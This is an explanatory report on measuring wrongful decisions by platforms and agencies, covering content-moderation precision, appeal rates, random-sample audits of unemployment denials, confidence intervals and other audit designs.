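Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates the precision of its enforcement across the whole platform, with a 95% confidence interval. Staff sample content that Meta has acted against and label each item as violating or not violating its policies. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. The samples cover several languages and most of the company's enforcement of its Community Standards. Because Meta samples from the content it acted against and not from appeals, the estimate includes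 mistakes that nobody appealed.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company counts wrongful removals by estimating precision separately for each type of violation. If it removed 100 million spam posts with 98% precision and 10 million violent posts with 70% precision, it would make two million mistakes on spam and three million on violence. Overall precision would be 95.5%, but applying that average to the violent posts would give only 450,000 mistakes.

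The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports Meta's totals for the third quarter of 2025: more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day combined. Meta instead emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. Both figures are accurate, but the percentage is calculated over hundreds of billions of posts, most of which gave Meta no reason to intervene.

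These estimates are better evidence than any appeal rate, but outsiders can't check them. Meta's labellers apply Meta's rules, and the company's explanation of its method gives no sample sizes. A change in how they label posts could also look like a change in accuracy. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because the company had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. A similar change could explain at least part of Instagram's rise in precision from 87% to 92%.

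An average can also hide a short-lived failure. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period.

### Where appeals and samples disagree

Meta's EU report gives the number of appeals for each type of violation. The rates below are approximate, because some appeals concern removals from earlier periods.

| Reason for removal from Facebook | Posts removed | Appealed | Appeals won | Restored, as a share of removals |
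|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
| All posts | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

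Meta restored 2.5% of the posts it had removed for hateful conduct and the same share of those it had removed for cybersecurity reasons. But users appealed hateful-conduct removals eight times as often and usually lost, while those who appealed cybersecurity removals nearly always won. If unappealed removals were wrong no more often than appealed ones, at most 12% of hateful-conduct removals and 94% of cybersecurity removals were mistakes, so Meta has much more reason to sample unappealed removals for cybersecurity than for hateful conduct.

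Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong, so we can roughly calculate how many errors appeals missed. The estimate largely excludes spam. Excluding spam, Meta removed 12.9 million posts in the EU, users appealed 14.5% of these removals, and Meta restored 680,000 posts. If the estimate holds for these removals, Meta made between 1.3 million and 2.6 million mistakes, and appeals corrected at most 26% to 53% of them. Between 5.5% and 17% of the unappealed removals would then have been wrong, compared with 36% of the appealed ones.

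This calculation assumes that the worldwide estimate applies to the EU and that Meta decided every appeal correctly. The result is still similar to that for Medicare Advantage, where about 11% of unappealed denials were wrong.

Some appeals may have failed because users couldn't make their case. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta's appeals process does not let people in the EU explain their objections or supply supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. Its median time to decide an appeal on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, which may leave little time to consider context.

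Before Meta published precision figures, it used appeals to measure the accuracy of its software in the EU. Its "automation overturn rate" is the share of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta called the rate a rough indicator of accuracy, while acknowledging that some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed. For Facebook and Instagram combined, the rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages had rates above the combined figure, presumably because that figure includes many automated actions that users seldom contest, such as closing fake accounts.

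A high rate in one language may mean that the software understands it poorly, or that its speakers appeal more often. After launching a tool, Meta monitors how many users appeal and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. They are less likely to notice a fault that mostly affects people who don't appeal, although Meta says that it also audits random samples of decisions.

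TikTok seems to reinstate a larger share of removed videos than its reported error rate implies. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists 175.3 million videos removed worldwide and 8.4 million reinstated, or 4.8%. TikTok's precision figure for the EU implies that only 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. The figures cover different regions, and the worldwide total includes removals by staff, who may make more mistakes. TikTok may also reinstate videos whose removal its quality checks would not count as an error.

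TikTok's totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) counted about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, while Social Media Today reports about 112 million for the second half. A fourfold rise in six months probably reflects a change in what TikTok counts. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a total of about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them made by software. TikTok had cut its EU moderation staff by 41% since October 2024, leaving fewer people to notice the software's mistakes.

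### Copyright claims

Copyright enforcement follows the same pattern, except that another private party often makes the accusation. YouTube's Content ID system compares each upload with files from film studios, record labels and other rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. If the uploader disputes the claim, the rights holder decides whether to withdraw it. An uploader who loses can appeal, but the rights holder may then file a formal takedown request, which can put a strike on the uploader's account.

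In the first half of 2021, YouTube reported about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. At least 0.3% of all claims therefore failed. If undisputed claims were no worse than disputed ones, up to 60% of all claims could have been invalid. By 2024, Content ID was generating more than two billion claims a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%.

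Rights holders usually choose to take the revenue and leave the video up, so someone whose holiday video earns nothing has little to gain from disputing a bad claim. The 60% figure is also an imperfect measure of error. A claim lapses if the rights holder doesn't respond within 30 days, so some uploaders may have won only because nobody answered.

Facebook's EU figures combine copyright removals with those for trademarks and other intellectual property. For ordinary posts, users appealed 9.2% of these removals and won 21% of the appeals. Both rates were much lower on Marketplace, where people list goods for sale. Sellers there appealed 1.3% of removals and won 3% of those appeals. Marketplace removals may be more accurate, or sellers may find it easier to post a new listing than to appeal.

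Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked copyright complaints directly in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from more than 108 million that rights holders and their agents sent over six months in 2013, nearly all to Google's search engine. Automated systems generated most of them. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would amount to about 4.5 million requests in the full collection. They also found that 28.4% of requests had features that raised questions about their validity, such as a possible fair use defence.

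The 4.2% is a cautious estimate of the error rate, because it counts only mistakes that were obvious from the request and the page. A court might have upheld many of the requests in the 28.4%, so that figure is not an error rate. Both figures describe the requests, not Google's decisions, because Google could refuse a bad request. Online services told the researchers that users rarely sent counter-notices, the formal way to contest a takedown, so a count of counter-notices would have missed nearly all of these problems.

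### Outside dispute bodies

EU users who lose or skip an internal appeal can ask an independent body to review the platform's decision. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

One of these bodies may reverse a decision without anyone having looked at the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) explains that if a platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

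| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Users won 88% of all cases, including those decided in their favour by default. If the centre had reviewed every case, it could have overturned between 17% and 88%, depending on what the missing posts contained.

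Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, although the centre says users had provided the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. The centre overturned 35% of the few suspensions it reviewed across all platforms. Platforms may have sent the cases that were easiest to locate or defend, so this rate may not apply to the rest.

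Even the cases with a full review are unrepresentative. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of these cases, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up, and the centre sided with the groups 68% of the time. Campaigners looking for evidence of poor moderation will naturally submit strong cases. The centre also overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave up suspected scams. That is worrying alongside Meta's response to complaints about business content, but 45 disputes can't show how many scams Meta misses.

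Platforms don't have to follow these rulings. The centre knows of only a handful of the campaign groups' cases in which a platform followed one. In the others, platforms either rejected the centre's decision or did not respond.

A platform can object that a reviewer who disagrees with it has not necessarily found a mistake. The centre applies the platform's own policies, but rules about hatred or harassment require judgement. Suppose trained reviewers would split evenly on each of 100 borderline posts. A second reviewer would reverse about half of the first reviewer's decisions, even if both understood the rules. Since close cases are more likely to be disputed, such disagreements could account for a large share of reversals but only a small share of all decisions.

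The centre's record on hate speech gives this objection some support. It overturned 70% of decisions to leave such posts up but only 45% of decisions to remove them, which could mean it interprets the rules more strictly than the platforms do. The campaign groups' choice of cases could also explain the difference. Meta could help settle this by publishing how often its two labellers disagree about the same post in its precision samples.

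Some of the reversals are hard to explain as disagreements between the centre and Meta over what the rules mean. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation called Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's policy explicitly forbids such comparisons. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of the cases and overturned Meta's decision in all of them, but several of the posts were still online.

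## How does a random-sample audit work?

In 1974, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings could not ensure accuracy in American welfare programmes. Few claimants asked for a hearing, and those who did were not typical, so their rulings were poor evidence about everyone else's cases. He wanted agencies to measure their accuracy by checking samples of decisions. *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on his research. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied similar reasoning to automated decisions and proposed quality control as a partial replacement for safeguards that automation had made ineffective.

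In a random-sample audit, reviewers re-examine decisions chosen at random, so the results cover unappealed decisions too. The example used here is Denied Claims Accuracy, a programme in which American states audit their own refusals of unemployment benefits under federal rules.

### Listing the decisions and drawing the sample

An audit starts from a list of every decision it is supposed to cover, because a decision missing from the list cannot be selected. A social media platform's list would include decisions to quietly show posts to fewer people as well as decisions to remove them.

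According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, states list their new denials for these audits each week in three categories. Monetary denials go to people who had not earned enough to qualify. Separation denials concern how someone left their job, for example by quitting. Nonseparation denials cover all other reasons, such as not looking for work.

Software then picks cases from each list at regular intervals, beginning at a random point. To choose three cases from a list of 300, it might start at number 37, then take numbers 137 and 237. The department supplies the random starting numbers, which makes it harder for a state to steer the draw away from embarrassing cases. Each state must draw at least 150 denials in each category a year.

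States wait two weeks before listing monetary denials for the audit, because some people qualify once their wages from another state arrive. An audit that listed the same denials on the day they were issued would find more errors.

### Gathering fresh evidence

The investigator reads the agency's file, then tries to contact the claimant, the employers and anyone else with relevant information, such as a doctor or a union. This takes far more work than rereading the file, but it finds errors that rereading would miss.

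In *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, Woodbury and Vroman (2001) analysed a trial of the programme in five states in 1997–98. Investigators judged 16% of monetary denials to be wrong. In 39% of those cases, the agency could not have detected the mistake, because an employer had misreported the worker's wages. Auditors who relied on the agency's records alone would presumably have missed these cases and reported an error rate of about 10%.

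The error rate an audit finds can also depend on how investigators collect evidence. In 1991, the Department of Labor tested telephone interviews in four states as a cheaper way to audit benefit payments. They cost about half as much as in-person interviews. In one state, both methods found nearly the same rate of overpayment, but in the other three, the telephone estimate was 60% of the in-person estimate. By 2023, investigators were interviewing fewer than 1% of denied claimants in person.

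### Judging each decision

The investigator next compares the evidence with the reference standard, which here is the state's unemployment law. The audit covers only the issue on which the agency based its denial. For example, a denial for being unavailable for work counts as wrong if the investigator finds that the person was available, even if they were ineligible for another reason, such as having quit their last job without good cause.

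The programme counts wrongful denials separately from denials that were right but made for the wrong reason or by the wrong procedure. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports, for example, that 97% of California's monetary denials in 2023 contained some error, but only 26% were wrongful. In most of the faulty cases, the state had not properly checked whether the person qualified on more recent earnings, but the person turned out not to qualify anyway.

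Ideally, reviewers would not know what the agency originally decided, because that knowledge could influence their own judgement. In Denied Claims Accuracy, they can't avoid knowing, since every file in the sample is a denial. An auditor could solve this by mixing in an equal number of approvals and removing the decision from each file. That would double the work, but it would also let the auditor measure wrongful approvals.

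### What the unemployment audits found

The trial recorded which denials people had appealed, so it also tested how well appeals find errors.

| Type of denial | Denials audited | Wrong | Appealed | Share of wrong denials that people appealed | Wrong after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 901 | 16.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 11.2% |
| Separation | 1,006 | 8.7% | 17.3% | about 28% | 6.4% |
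| Nonseparation | 1,004 | 15.0% | 7.1% | under 9% | 12.9% |

Only seven people appealed a monetary denial, and the investigators thought all seven denials were correct. Nobody appealed any of the 140 or so wrongful denials. In this sample, unappealed denials were wrong more often than appealed ones, so the overturn rate would not be a safe upper limit on the error rate. But seven appeals are too few to establish a pattern. If appealed and unappealed denials had been equally likely to be wrong, there would have been about a 30% chance that all seven were correct.

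About 13% of the appealed separation denials were wrong, compared with roughly 8% of those not appealed, so appeals did pick out errors to some extent. By the time the trial's data were collected, 110 of the 174 appeals had ended and 39 had succeeded, an overturn rate of 35%, or four times the error rate. However, investigators had judged 24 of those 39 denials correct. In those cases, the appeal may have brought out new evidence, or the investigators may have been wrong.

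The last column leaves out wrongful denials that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. The rate before corrections describes how accurately an agency decides, but the rate after them is closer to what matters to claimants because it counts people still going without benefits.

The national figures for the year to June 2023 give both rates. The margins are for 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of denial | Denials audited | All denials | Wrong | Wrong after corrections |
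|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 1.43 million | 11.3% ± 0.8 | 9.6% ± 0.7 |
| Separation | 7,719 | 1.41 million | 11.1% ± 0.7 | 9.4% ± 0.6 |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 3.30 million | 12.9% ± 0.7 | 10.8% ± 0.6 |

Combining the three categories in proportion to their size gives an error rate of 12.1%, or about 743,000 wrongful denials in a year. Some people will have received more than one. Agencies and appeals had corrected about 119,000 of these denials, or 16%, before investigators finished their audits. The error rate is close to the 13% that the health department's inspector general found in a sample of Medicare Advantage authorization denials.

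O'Rourke, writing for a workers' rights group, puts the share of denials that were improper between 9% and 19% over the decade to 2023. The rate for monetary denials reached 17.7% in 2020, then fell to 8.5% in 2022. There are no figures for 2021 because of the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Labor has since added files on 2024 denials to *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*. States had until November 21, 2025 to complete their cases for 2025, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025).

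### How precise is a sample of 150?

Another random sample of the same denials would give a slightly different error rate. If *p* is the share of reviewed decisions found to be wrong and *n* is the number reviewed, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose a state reviews 150 denials and finds that 11% were wrong. The standard error is the square root of 0.11 × 0.89/150, or 0.0255. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 6% to 16%. If the state repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate.

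The precision of the estimate hardly depends on the total number of denials, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them. A sample of 150 files gives about the same precision for an agency that issues 10,000 denials a year as for one that issues 10 million. A large deployer therefore can't reasonably object that it makes too many decisions to audit.

A small audit is enough to find a serious problem. California reviewed 128 nonseparation denials in 2023 and estimated that 36% were wrong, plus or minus nine points. Even the low end of that range, 27%, is more than twice the national rate. But small audits are poor at detecting gradual change. If a state found that 11% of 150 denials were wrong one year and 9% of 150 the next, the two-point drop could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be almost seven points. Halving that margin would require reviewing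 four times as many denials each year.

### Rare errors, and audits that find none

Rare errors require larger samples. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, an auditor needs approximately this many decisions:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

In the table, the margin is always half of the error rate.

| True error rate | Margin | Decisions to review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ± 10 points | 62 |
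| 10% | ± 5 points | 139 |
| 1% | ± 0.5 points | 1,522 |
| 0.1% | ± 0.05 points | 15,352 |

The simple interval becomes unreliable when an audit finds only a few errors. Arkansas's estimate for nonseparation denials in 2023 was 1.85%, plus or minus 2.15 points, so the interval includes error rates below zero. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, work better in such cases. For three errors in 150 files, the Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%.

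If an audit finds no errors, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the auditor had proved that every decision was right. The official results for unemployment payments, for example, list the underpaid share of Florida's benefits as 0.000%, plus or minus 0.000%, based on 485 payments.

A better guide is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If none of the 485 payments in Florida was too low, up to 0.6% of all payments could still have been too low. For an audit of 150 denials with no errors, the upper limit is 2%, or 2,000 wrongful denials for an insurer that issued 100,000. To show with the same confidence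 that fewer than one in 1,000 denials is wrong, an auditor would need to review about 3,000 denials without finding an error.

### Sampling some decisions more heavily

Auditors often divide decisions into groups, called strata, and sample some groups more heavily than others. They might do this because errors in one group are especially serious, or because a simple random sample would contain too few cases from that group.

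Suppose the invented insurer's 10,000 denials consist of 8,000 for routine care and 2,000 for expensive treatment. Auditors review 200 of each and find 30 errors among the routine denials (15%) and 80 among the expensive ones (40%). Pooling the files would give an error rate of 110/400, or 27.5%. That is too high, because expensive denials make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all denials. The auditors should multiply each group's error rate by its share of the total:

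0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%

The margin of error also depends on the weights. For each group, the auditors square its share of all denials and multiply by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. They then add the results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. The margin here is 4.2 points, slightly wider than the 3.9 points from a simple random sample of 400. But the estimate for expensive treatments is much more precise, with a margin of 6.8 points, compared with nearly 11 if the auditors had reviewed only the 80 or so expected in a simple sample.

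Denied Claims Accuracy uses weights for a similar reason. In 2023, Georgia audited 146 of about 14,000 monetary denials, and California audited 134 of about 157,000. Each audited case in California therefore represents roughly 12 times as many denials as each one in Georgia.

Past audits can show which groups to sample more heavily. In 7% of monetary denials in 2023, the agency had recalculated the person's eligibility before the audit without considering earnings outside the usual period. These cases accounted for 36% of wrongful monetary denials. Woodbury and Vroman's trial is less helpful for choosing other groups to sample. They found that denials based on earnings in more than one state were unusually likely to be wrong, but errors in separation and nonseparation denials were largely random.

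### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Confidence intervals allow for the luck of the draw, but not for reviewers who misjudge the files. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests that also works for audits. It needs two facts about the reviewers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that they recognise as wrong, and specificity is the share of right decisions that they recognise as right. Then:

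true error rate = (observed error rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers judge 11% of denials to be wrong, and they catch 90% of wrong denials (sensitivity) and uphold 95% of right ones (specificity). The corrected error rate is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06/0.85, or 7.1%. In every 1,000 denials, the reviewers would catch 64 of the 71 errors but also object to 46 denials that were right. With a sample of 150, the correction increases the margin of error from 5.0 to 5.9 points, even if we know the reviewers' accuracy exactly.

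When most decisions are right, specificity matters most. With a specificity of 89%, the corrected error rate would be zero, because false alarms alone could account for the entire observed 11%. Lenient reviewers make the observed rate too low. If they never object to a correct denial but miss half of the wrongful ones, an observed rate of 11% means a true rate of 22%.

An auditor can estimate sensitivity and specificity by asking a more expert panel to re-examine some of the files, including files that the first reviewer passed. A panel that sees only the suspected errors can identify false alarms, but not errors that the first reviewer missed. The auditor could also plant files whose answers experts have already agreed on.

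It is cheaper to have two people review the same files and see how often they agree, but high agreement can be misleading. If two reviewers each objected to a random 10% of files without reading them, they would still agree on 82%, mostly because both had passed the file. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the reviewers agreed on 91% of files, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.5. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

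Some cases may have no single right answer. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that equally competent staff could reach different decisions on the same evidence in many disability cases. Mashaw explains in *How Much of What Quality?* (1980) that disability is a matter of degree, but the decision has to be yes or no. For claimants near the line, either decision might be defensible. An audit could report these cases separately instead of forcing reviewers to call each decision right or wrong.

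### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

A quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how a lenient standard can make a random-sample audit nearly useless. The board decides appeals from veterans who were refused disability benefits. For almost 15 years, a team of staff attorneys reviewed a random sample of between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before issuing it. The board used the results to report its accuracy and hoped the reviews would reduce the number of decisions that a higher court later reversed or sent back.

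Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other respect. Daniel Ho and co-authors used this as a natural experiment in a 2019 study of nearly 600,000 cases. If the reviews had corrected important errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have found fault with fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

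They attributed this to the reviewing attorneys' standard, since the attorneys were supposed to object only to clear errors. The board reported accuracy rates above 90%, yet the court reversed or sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. That contrast alone proves little, since veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence because it compares similar cases. Internal records also suggested that the board's two aims conflicted, since every error the attorneys identified lowered the accuracy score used to judge the board.

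Suppose 20% of decisions were wrong and reviewers objected to only a quarter of those. The agency would report 95% accuracy. Its reviews also could not improve many decisions, because judges would receive objections to only 5% of the drafts reviewed.

Writing about a similar programme for Social Security disability claims, Mashaw defended reviewers who look only for clear errors. Mashaw thought it was too simple to weigh the cost of decisions against their overall accuracy, because errors differ in importance. An award was then worth about $30,000 on average and a decision cost less than $500, so by that calculation, spending 60% more on each decision would be worthwhile if it made decisions one percentage point more accurate. But denying benefits to someone who is severely disabled does much more harm than misjudging a borderline claim, and clear errors are also cheaper to find.

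Counting only clear errors is a reasonable way to decide which errors to correct, but a poor way to measure accuracy unless the agency explains that it did so. Reviewers could grade each error as clear or debatable, and the agency could then focus on correcting the clear ones while still publishing both rates.

The board still checks a random sample of draft decisions each month for types of error it defines itself, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits*. It also tracks the outcomes when veterans challenge its decisions in court.

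### When investigators can't reach the claimant

Denied Claims Accuracy lacks information from many claimants, although states completed about 97% of their 2023 cases. A case is complete when a supervisor signs it off, even if nobody has spoken to the claimant. Investigators got no interview or questionnaire from the claimant in 57% of monetary cases, 49% of separation cases and 43% of nonseparation cases. Some of these claimants had moved or found a new job.

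The Department of Labor says investigators can usually reach an informed decision from agency records, employers and other sources. That is plausible for monetary denials, which depend largely on wages, but less so when a worker says they resigned because of unsafe conditions and the employer says they simply left. If the investigator hears only from the employer, the denial will probably look correct.

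Suppose investigators interview half of the claimants in a sample and find that 15% of their denials were wrong. They can't reach the other half, and find errors in only 7% of those cases. They report an error rate of 11%. If the people they couldn't reach were wrongly denied as often as those they interviewed, the true rate is 15%.

People who respond to investigators can differ from people who don't. In the department's data on benefit payments, investigators found errors in 14% of payments when the claimant answered their questions and 25% when the claimant did not. Part of the gap may exist because failing to respond can itself make someone ineligible. With denials, a missing interview is more likely to hide an error, so the department could publish separate error rates for cases with and without an interview. It could also randomly choose 20 or 30 of the claimants who weren't interviewed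 in each state, spend more on finding them, and use their cases to estimate the error rate for the rest.

### Who employs the auditor?

The investigators work for the states whose denials they check, although the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) calls them independent. The department reduces the risk of bias by setting the procedures, monitoring the states' work and having other states take part in reviews of completed audits. It also commissioned an outside evaluation of the programme's methods. Potter, Ziegler and colleagues visited eight states and proposed changes in *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology Evaluation* (2014). Some states report high error rates, which suggests that their investigators are willing to find fault, but investigators elsewhere may be less strict.

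It also matters whom reviewers report to. Until about 1990, quality reviewers in the regional offices of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported to the manager whose division they were checking. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* describes the department's plan to have them report to the regional director instead. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although the director would presumably also prefer good results.

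A customer or regulator can hire an outside auditor. Nevada's health plan for public employees used a firm called CTI to check a random sample of claims handled by its administrator, UMR. UMR had promised in its contract to process 98% of claims accurately. CTI's estimate for the last quarter of fiscal 2024 was 97.5%. UMR also missed its target for financial accuracy and owed penalties of about $34,000, or 2.5% of its fees for the quarter.

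An auditor hired this way has less reason to be lenient than the administrator's own staff, but the contract can still specify the wrong measure. The invented insurer gets 97.1% of its 100,000 claims right, so it would come close to a 98% target despite wrongly denying 2,000 patients. Since nine in ten of its decisions are approvals, a random sample of 200 claims would contain only about 20 denials, about four of them wrongful. A customer who cares about wrongful denials should require a separate sample of denials with its own target.

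### Audits that check only payments

Some audits leave out denials. The Department of Labor began randomly auditing unemployment payments in 1987. It tested audits of denials around the same time, but when the five-state trial began a decade later, it still had no regular measure of how often states wrongly refused benefits.

An audit of payments can find people who received too much or too little, but not people who received nothing. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at 12.65% of benefits in 2025 and underpayments at 0.50%, or $179 million. These figures leave out wrongful denials, and the department does not estimate what those cost claimants.

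Woodbury and Vroman estimated how much claimants lost to wrongful denials in 1998 by multiplying the number of these denials by the weekly benefits people would probably have received and the number of weeks they lost. They had to assume that the five states in the trial were typical of the country. They also reduced the number of wrongful monetary denials by about a quarter, because many people who qualify on their earnings are denied payment for other reasons. They put the loss at between $565 million and $625 million, just over 3% of all regular benefits. If the share were still 3% in 2025, claimants would have lost about $1.1 billion, six times the official figure for underpayments.

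Measuring only payments can also reward a state for denying more claims. Suppose a state pays $100 million in benefits, of which $13 million goes to people who aren't entitled to it. It then tightens its rules and refuses $10 million in claims it would have paid before, half of them valid. Overpayments fall to $8 million out of $90 million, so the published overpayment rate drops from 13% to 8.9%. Only an audit of denials would reveal the $5 million that the state now wrongly withholds.

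## Which other designs find errors that no one contests?

A random-sample audit works only if reviewers can tell whether each decision was right. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist, as when a lender rejects a borrower and nobody can find out whether they would have repaid the loan. In other cases, experts charge too much to examine enough files. Other designs can help in these situations, and one of them doesn't need the deployer's files.

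### Test cases with known answers

An auditor can invent applicants, work out what the rules entitle each one to, enter their details into the system and compare its answers with the correct ones. Escher and Banovic (2020) did this in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* to test "Do I Qualify?", a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they could get public benefits. People can't appeal the website's mistakes because it gives advice rather than official decisions.

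The researchers built 68,983 test households from census survey data, using estimates for missing details such as savings. A program entered each household into the website and recorded the answers. A researcher trained in law and computer science translated the eligibility rules into code, and the team looked for households where the code and the website gave different answers.

The website classed every household as ineligible for subsidised child care, although 3,198 of them qualified under the strictest reading of the rules. It also classed a family of five with an income of $828,500 as eligible for free or cheaper school meals, for which the income limit was $55,815.

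Changing one fact at a time can reveal the cause of an error. The website refused food assistance to a family in which the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the website accepted the family. The rules exclude a schoolchild's earnings, so the software was evidently counting income it should have ignored.

The results don't show how many real people received wrong advice. About 4.6% of the test households were wrongly refused child care, but the share could be much higher among parents who used the website to ask about child care. Similarly, a single invented worker with five weeks of wages could have exposed the averaging fault in Michigan's MiDAS, but couldn't have shown how many fraud findings depended on it.

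Test cases also miss errors that arise before the software receives the facts, such as when a letter is lost. The auditor's version of the rules can be wrong too. Pennsylvania's own cash assistance manual still described a programme that had ended in August 2019. This design therefore suits clear rules, such as income limits, better than questions of medical judgement.

Escher and Banovic could test the website without official permission because it didn't ask users to certify their answers. False details on a real benefits application can lead to fraud charges, so an auditor needs the agency's cooperation to test the official system.

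### The same case twice

If a deployer decides the same case twice and gets different answers, at least one decision is wrong, provided the rules allow only one answer. An insurer could run 1,000 claims through its software twice, or give them to two reviewers who don't see each other's decisions. If the answers differ for 60 claims, at least 60 of the 2,000 decisions (3%) are wrong. In general, the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement.

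There is no corresponding upper limit, because two matching answers can both be wrong. For example, Robodebt's averaging formula would have produced the same unlawful debt however many times the department ran it.

Members of the Australian tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, which provided an unplanned test of consistency. If there was one right answer, at least 21% of these decisions got that point wrong, but the disagreement alone could not show which group was wrong.

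Many decisions depend on estimates that can reasonably differ. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) notes that property websites such as Zillow and Redfin tend to publish significantly different values for the same house. A property tax auditor would have to decide how large a difference counts as an error before using repeated valuations to find errors.

### Approving some requests at random

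A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, which is an example of the selective labels problem described earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and co-authors with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can fundamentally limit what we learn about alternative decisions. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

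The problem affects many fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, child welfare, credit and content moderation.

Statistical adjustments often can't make up for missing outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. These corrections typically give more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. If every loan officer rejects applicants without a bank account, there are no similar borrowers to give more weight to.

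A deployer can get the missing evidence by approving a random share of the requests it would normally deny. When Stripe, a payments company, blocks a payment as fraudulent, it can't see whether the customer would have reported fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains that adding randomness to live decisions lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

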